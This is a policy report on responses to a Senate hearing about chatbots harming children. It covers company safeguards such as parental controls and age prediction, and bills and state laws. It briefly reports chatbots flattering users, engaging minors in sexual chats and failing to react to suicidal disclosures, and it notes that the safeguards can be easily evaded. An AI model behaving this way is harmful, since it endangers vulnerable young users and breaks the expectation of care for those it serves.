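Plaintiffs who allege a design defect often point to a safer design the maker could have used. The National Law Review doubts that this approach fits language models neatly, because nobody programs a particular reply and even developers can't fully explain one. But a plaintiff doesn't need to explain a reply to show that the company could have put a filter, a time limit or a human reviewer around the model. Safeguards the company added later are useful evidence of what was possible. California normally keeps such evidence from a jury deciding whether a company was negligent, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply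 to strict liability. The dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service may therefore also affect whether jurors hear about the changes OpenAI made after Adam's death.

### OpenAI's parental controls and age prediction

OpenAI promised parental controls on 2 September 2025, two weeks before the hearing, and launched them on 29 September. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory, voice mode and image generation. Linked teenage accounts also get stricter limits on graphic content and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Parents cannot read the conversations, but if OpenAI's software detects signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review them and may alert the parent.

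The teenager has to agree to the link and can later undo it, although the parent then receives a notice. A teenager can also avoid the controls by using a second account, as Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, did in about five minutes. The states that sued in October 2026 also complain that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to evade.

An even larger problem is that parents will use the controls only if they see a reason to. The Raines saw no reason until after Adam died, and Doe's own controls did not show her what Character.AI was sending her son.

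Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents do nothing. OpenAI announced it on the morning of the hearing and began introducing it in January 2026. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours of use and the age the user gave. Users it classifies as minors get the teenage version, and adults it misclassifies can verify their age with a selfie. In September, OpenAI planned for that version to refuse flirtatious talk and any discussion of suicide, even in fiction. The company also said it would try to contact the parents of a minor with suicidal thoughts, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent.

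A lawsuit over a later death will test these promises. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News, his family alleges that he had been telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts since late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. If the allegations are true, either OpenAI's age prediction classified him as an adult, or the protections for minors failed or had not been extended to him.

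OpenAI also changed its models. It reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 responded as the company intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. In its November tests, Common Sense Media also found improvement when teenagers spoke explicitly, but not when the signs were subtler. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the California cases, from ChatGPT.

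### Character.AI's ban and Meta's pause

Character.AI made the biggest change. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, in which they can write anything to a character and get a reply. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit and ended access by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company used its own age-estimation model and outside verification services to find minors who gave a false age.

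The ban depends on the age check, but not on a parent or on the chatbot detecting a crisis. It covers only one company's app, so a teenager who loses access can move to a competitor such as PolyBuzz.

In late August 2025, after Reuters had revealed internal Meta rules that allowed "sensual" chats with children, Meta said it would train its AI to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm or eating disorders with them. It also said it would restrict which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced that parents would be able to block these characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to them while it built a new version. The suspension also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction identified as teenagers.

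Meta's general assistant remained available to teenagers. That leaves much of Torney's complaint untouched, since it concerned Meta AI itself.

### What the hearing can take credit for

OpenAI had announced its parental controls and Meta its first restrictions before the hearing, so the hearing cannot have caused them. OpenAI may have timed its 16 September announcement for the hearing, but it also faced the Raines' lawsuit. Character.AI attributed its ban to news reports and questions from regulators. By then it also faced several lawsuits, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into AI companions. The hearing probably added to this pressure, but it is unclear how much.

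Prinstein told Booker in his written answers that parental controls were useful but "do not go nearly far enough", in part because "the fundamental problem lies in the product's design, not its use."

By that standard, OpenAI's parental controls do little, because they leave the work to families. Age prediction comes closer to the protective default Prinstein had recommended. Only the changes to the models alter how the chatbot itself behaves, and most of what OpenAI reported about them concerns crises rather than the everyday agreement with users that worried him. Character.AI removed the risky design only for minors. They regain open-ended chat at 18, several years before the brain's restraints mature, by Prinstein's account.

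## What legislators did after the hearing

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors covers only one app. The GUARD Act (S. 3062), a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require every company to bar minors from using AI companions. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted it or any other law on children's use of chatbots, but several states had passed their own.

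### What the GUARD Act would do

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, six weeks after the hearing. All seven senators who attended the hearing except Klobuchar sponsored it. Blumenthal said the bill resulted from his work with Hawley, including the hearing with the parents (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, 2026, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*).

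The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), defines a chatbot as software that accepts open-ended input and gives replies that are not fully predetermined. Programs that can only discuss one narrow subject, as an airline's booking assistant might, do not count. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user and does at least one of the following:

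- It keeps giving replies that suggest affection or attachment, or it engages in interactions in which the user discloses emotions.
- It has a persistent persona and presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity.

Character.AI's characters clearly fit the second description, and ChatGPT might fit the first. The amended bill replaced the original test, whether the developer had designed a chatbot for companionship, with one based on how the chatbot behaves. A homework tool could therefore become a companion if it answers a teenager's confidences as a friend would. This is close to Torney's broad use of the term. OpenAI could probably comply without barring minors from ChatGPT, by giving them a version that avoids such conversations.

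A company that offers a companion chatbot would have to require user accounts and freeze existing accounts until their owners proved they were adults. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could check an identity document, or rely on age information that a bank, app store or operating system had taken from one. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether someone is an adult. It would have to repeat the check periodically, and anyone identified as a minor would lose access, even with a parent's permission. The original bill would have required accounts and age checks for every chatbot, not just companions.

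The disclosure rules still cover all chatbots and users of all ages. Each conversation would have to begin with a notice that the user is dealing with AI. The original bill also required this notice every 30 minutes. The committee removed that requirement, although Prinstein had asked for frequent reminders. Users would still be told at "reasonably regular intervals" that the chatbot does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. No chatbot could claim to be human or a licensed professional, such as a therapist.

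The bill would also create two crimes, which would likewise apply to all chatbots. One is to offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or describes such conduct to them erotically. The other concerns a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces" minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000 and no prison term. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* gave the maximum as $100,000, the figure in the original bill.

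The original text also covered chatbots that encourage or promote suicide, whatever the user's age. The narrower wording could matter in a case like Adam Raine's, where a court would have to decide whether the messages his father described amount to inducing suicide.

The US attorney general could also sue companies that break the rules on age checks, disclosures or access, for up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation. The bill gives families no right to sue.

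### Objections to the age checks and the ban

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, acknowledges that the amended definition of a companion is narrower but finds it unclear in borderline cases. If a student asks for help with an essay about her grandfather's death, for example, she is disclosing an emotion, and the company must decide whether a sympathetic reply simulates an emotional interaction. In a statement quoted by The Record, the group predicted that companies facing large fines "won't parse small distinctions" and would block minors entirely. The sponsors' best answer is that the amendment leaves minors free to use a chatbot that does not behave like a companion.

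Age checks also affect adults, because a company cannot identify minors without checking everyone. EFF points out that millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and that others may give up a service rather than identify themselves. EFF's *Tell Congress Oppose the GUARD Act* adds that the bill would push out smaller developers and strengthen the largest companies. The amended text would limit companies to the data needed for the check, require them to encrypt it and forbid them to share or sell it. It may also allow methods that need no document, such as estimating age from a selfie, if they are accurate enough. These provisions reduce the risk to privacy, but someone could still steal the data before the company deletes it.

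Blumenthal warned the committee that opponents would invoke the First Amendment, and he urged his colleagues to listen to the affected families. The families' accounts are a reason to act, but they don't resolve the First Amendment question. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The decision helps the sponsors where a chatbot offers sexual role-play, but it helps less with ordinary conversation, which minors have a right to read if a chatbot's output counts as speech.

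The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, opposes both age verification and blanket bans. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) recommends parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, so that children keep access to useful tools. Blumenthal rejected reliance on industry in his committee remarks, saying "I'm done with 'trust us'". The Raines' experience also counts against relying on parental controls. But ITIF's concern about useful tools is reasonable, because there is little evidence on what isolated teenagers would lose.

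The committee sent the amended bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. There was no public sign of a floor vote by early December. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, had reported that committee members expected the bill to be difficult to pass. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Bills that would let families sue

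Durbin announced a different approach at the hearing, and he and Hawley introduced it as the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people they injure sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. OpenAI could then no longer defeat such a federal claim by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. The bill would also stop companies from making users waive these rights through terms of service, which is relevant to the $100 liability cap Doe described. Families would still have to prove that the product caused the harm. The Judiciary Committee does not appear to have voted on the bill.

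On 16 November 2026, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill addressing Doe's other complaint, that Character Technologies had forced her into arbitration. Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the bill would stop companies from enforcing arbitration agreements made before a dispute when a minor suffers harm online. They presented it at a hearing on the gaming platform Roblox. Roblox replied that its legal position on arbitration was no measure of its safety record. That is true, but private arbitration makes a safety record harder for outsiders to examine.

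Another Hawley–Durbin bill would make it easier for victims of child sexual abuse to sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated it. According to Mollenkamp, its supporters hope to pass it as part of the annual defence bill. Durbin retires in January.

### The House and Senate packages

The chatbot rules that have advanced furthest are part of larger packages on children's online safety. On 29 June 2026 the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that the act would require new parental controls, including for AI chatbots. The act would also require chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

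In the Senate, the main bill is the Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, which would give online platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House did not take it up. On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA and several other bills. According to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026), the package would require AI companies to create "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots. The idea came from the CHATBOT Act by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, which Axios described in April in *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026).

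The KIDS Act leaves out the duty of care, and the two chambers had not settled this difference by mid-November. Free speech groups object to both approaches. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Roll Call that the government may address people who misuse a platform but may not redesign the places where people speak. Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's lead sponsor, in effect answered such objections by saying companies must accept responsibility for "the foreseeable harms that their products cause". Their disagreement closely resembles the dispute in the lawsuits over whether a chatbot is a product or speech.

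Senators also proposed narrower chatbot bills in 2026, none of which is known to have passed either chamber:

- John Curtis and Adam Schiff presented the SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) on 23 June. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) described it as a framework for safety, privacy and parental control that responds to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support.
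- Andy Kim and Jon Husted followed in July with a bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).
- Rick Scott wanted to prevent children from using AI as a therapist and to promote education about AI safety, as Arcand (2026) reported in *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist*.

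### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025, five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to send the orders. Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies enforce age limits and how they use or share what people tell a chatbot.

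The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex in June 2026 that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish the report in 2027. Such studies usually take about five years. He did not want to bring enforcement cases before he understood the market, and he hoped the findings would help legislators who had been relying on anecdotes and prominent incidents.

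The inquiry could give researchers some of the company data Prinstein wanted them to see, but the commission will decide what to publish. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported a further investigation in September 2026.

### What the states did, and what companies asked of them

New York passed a law on AI companions in May 2025, and California's legislature approved two bills days before the September hearing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed one, SB 243, on 13 October and vetoed the other, AB 1064.

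SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps against sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Few of the children in the Aura data would see that reminder. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

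The version that California's Senate had passed by 28 votes to 4 would have prohibited chatbots from manipulating users' engagement, according to Tech Oversight's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. The final law has no such general ban.

AB 1064 came closer to Prinstein's theory. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, or one that put agreement with the user above accuracy or the child's safety. The latter is a fair description of sycophancy. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. His objection had some merit, because no company can guarantee that a language model will never flatter a child.

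By June 2026, at least seven states, including Idaho, Oregon, Washington, Connecticut and Colorado, had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills by August and warned that a patchwork of laws would make compliance harder without protecting children much better.

The White House tried to prevent such a patchwork by offering to support KOSA and federal age verification if Congress blocked state AI laws, as Stan's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (2026) reported in June. The House did not include that trade in the KIDS Act, which lets states pass stricter laws. A group of 44 state attorneys general still feared that the act would weaken their powers, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported. Frank Pallone, who negotiated the compromise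 for the Democrats, replied that it was "a floor, not the ceiling".

Technology companies also tried to influence the state bills. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that they were seeking rules that would exempt some of their key products. In its proposals for federal law, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google accepts notices that chatbots are not sentient, a ban on gamified rewards and a procedure for questions about self-harm, none of which would prevent minors from using companion chatbots.

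Several state bills apply their child-safety rules only if the company knows that a user is a minor. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty", and Arizona's covered only minors with an account. Critics quoted in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* say these limits let companies ignore users who are probably children, including those who never register. But a stricter standard would encourage companies to check everyone's age, which EFF's Joe Mullin warned the KIDS Act would do. Legislators cannot fully avoid both problems, and the GUARD Act would require age checks for everyone who uses a companion.

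### Which of Prinstein's requests legislators took up

| Prinstein's request | GUARD Act as amended | Other bills, laws and inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, persistent notice that the user is dealing with AI | At the start of each conversation | KIDS Act requires disclosure; SB 243 adds three-hourly reminders for known minors |
| No posing as professionals | Bans claims to be a licensed professional, including a therapist | Scott's proposal concerns children's use of AI as a therapist |
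| Independent testing before release | No | AI LEAD Act would encourage testing indirectly, through liability |
| Most protective settings by default | No; excludes minors from companions | KIDS Act and Senate package rely largely on parental controls |
| Limits on use and sale of minors' data | Only for data from age checks | KIDS Act and Senate package include privacy protections |
| Money for long-term research and access to company data | No | FTC is collecting company data for its own study |
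| AI education in schools | No | Scott's proposal promotes AI safety education |
| Clear liability, including for deepfakes | Government can sue; families cannot | AI LEAD Act covers AI products; S. 1837 covers sexual deepfakes |
| *Not requested:* ban on companions for minors | Yes | AB 1064 would have imposed a conditional ban |

Legislators were most willing to adopt the requests that need the least evidence, such as disclosure and honesty about qualifications. The Senate also passed S. 1837, the bill on sexual deepfakes, in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, according to Mollenkamp.

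The GUARD Act's central measure, the ban on AI companions for minors, goes further than anything Prinstein recommended. But the bill would do nothing about sycophancy in the chatbots that minors could still use, and it would not fund the research he wanted.
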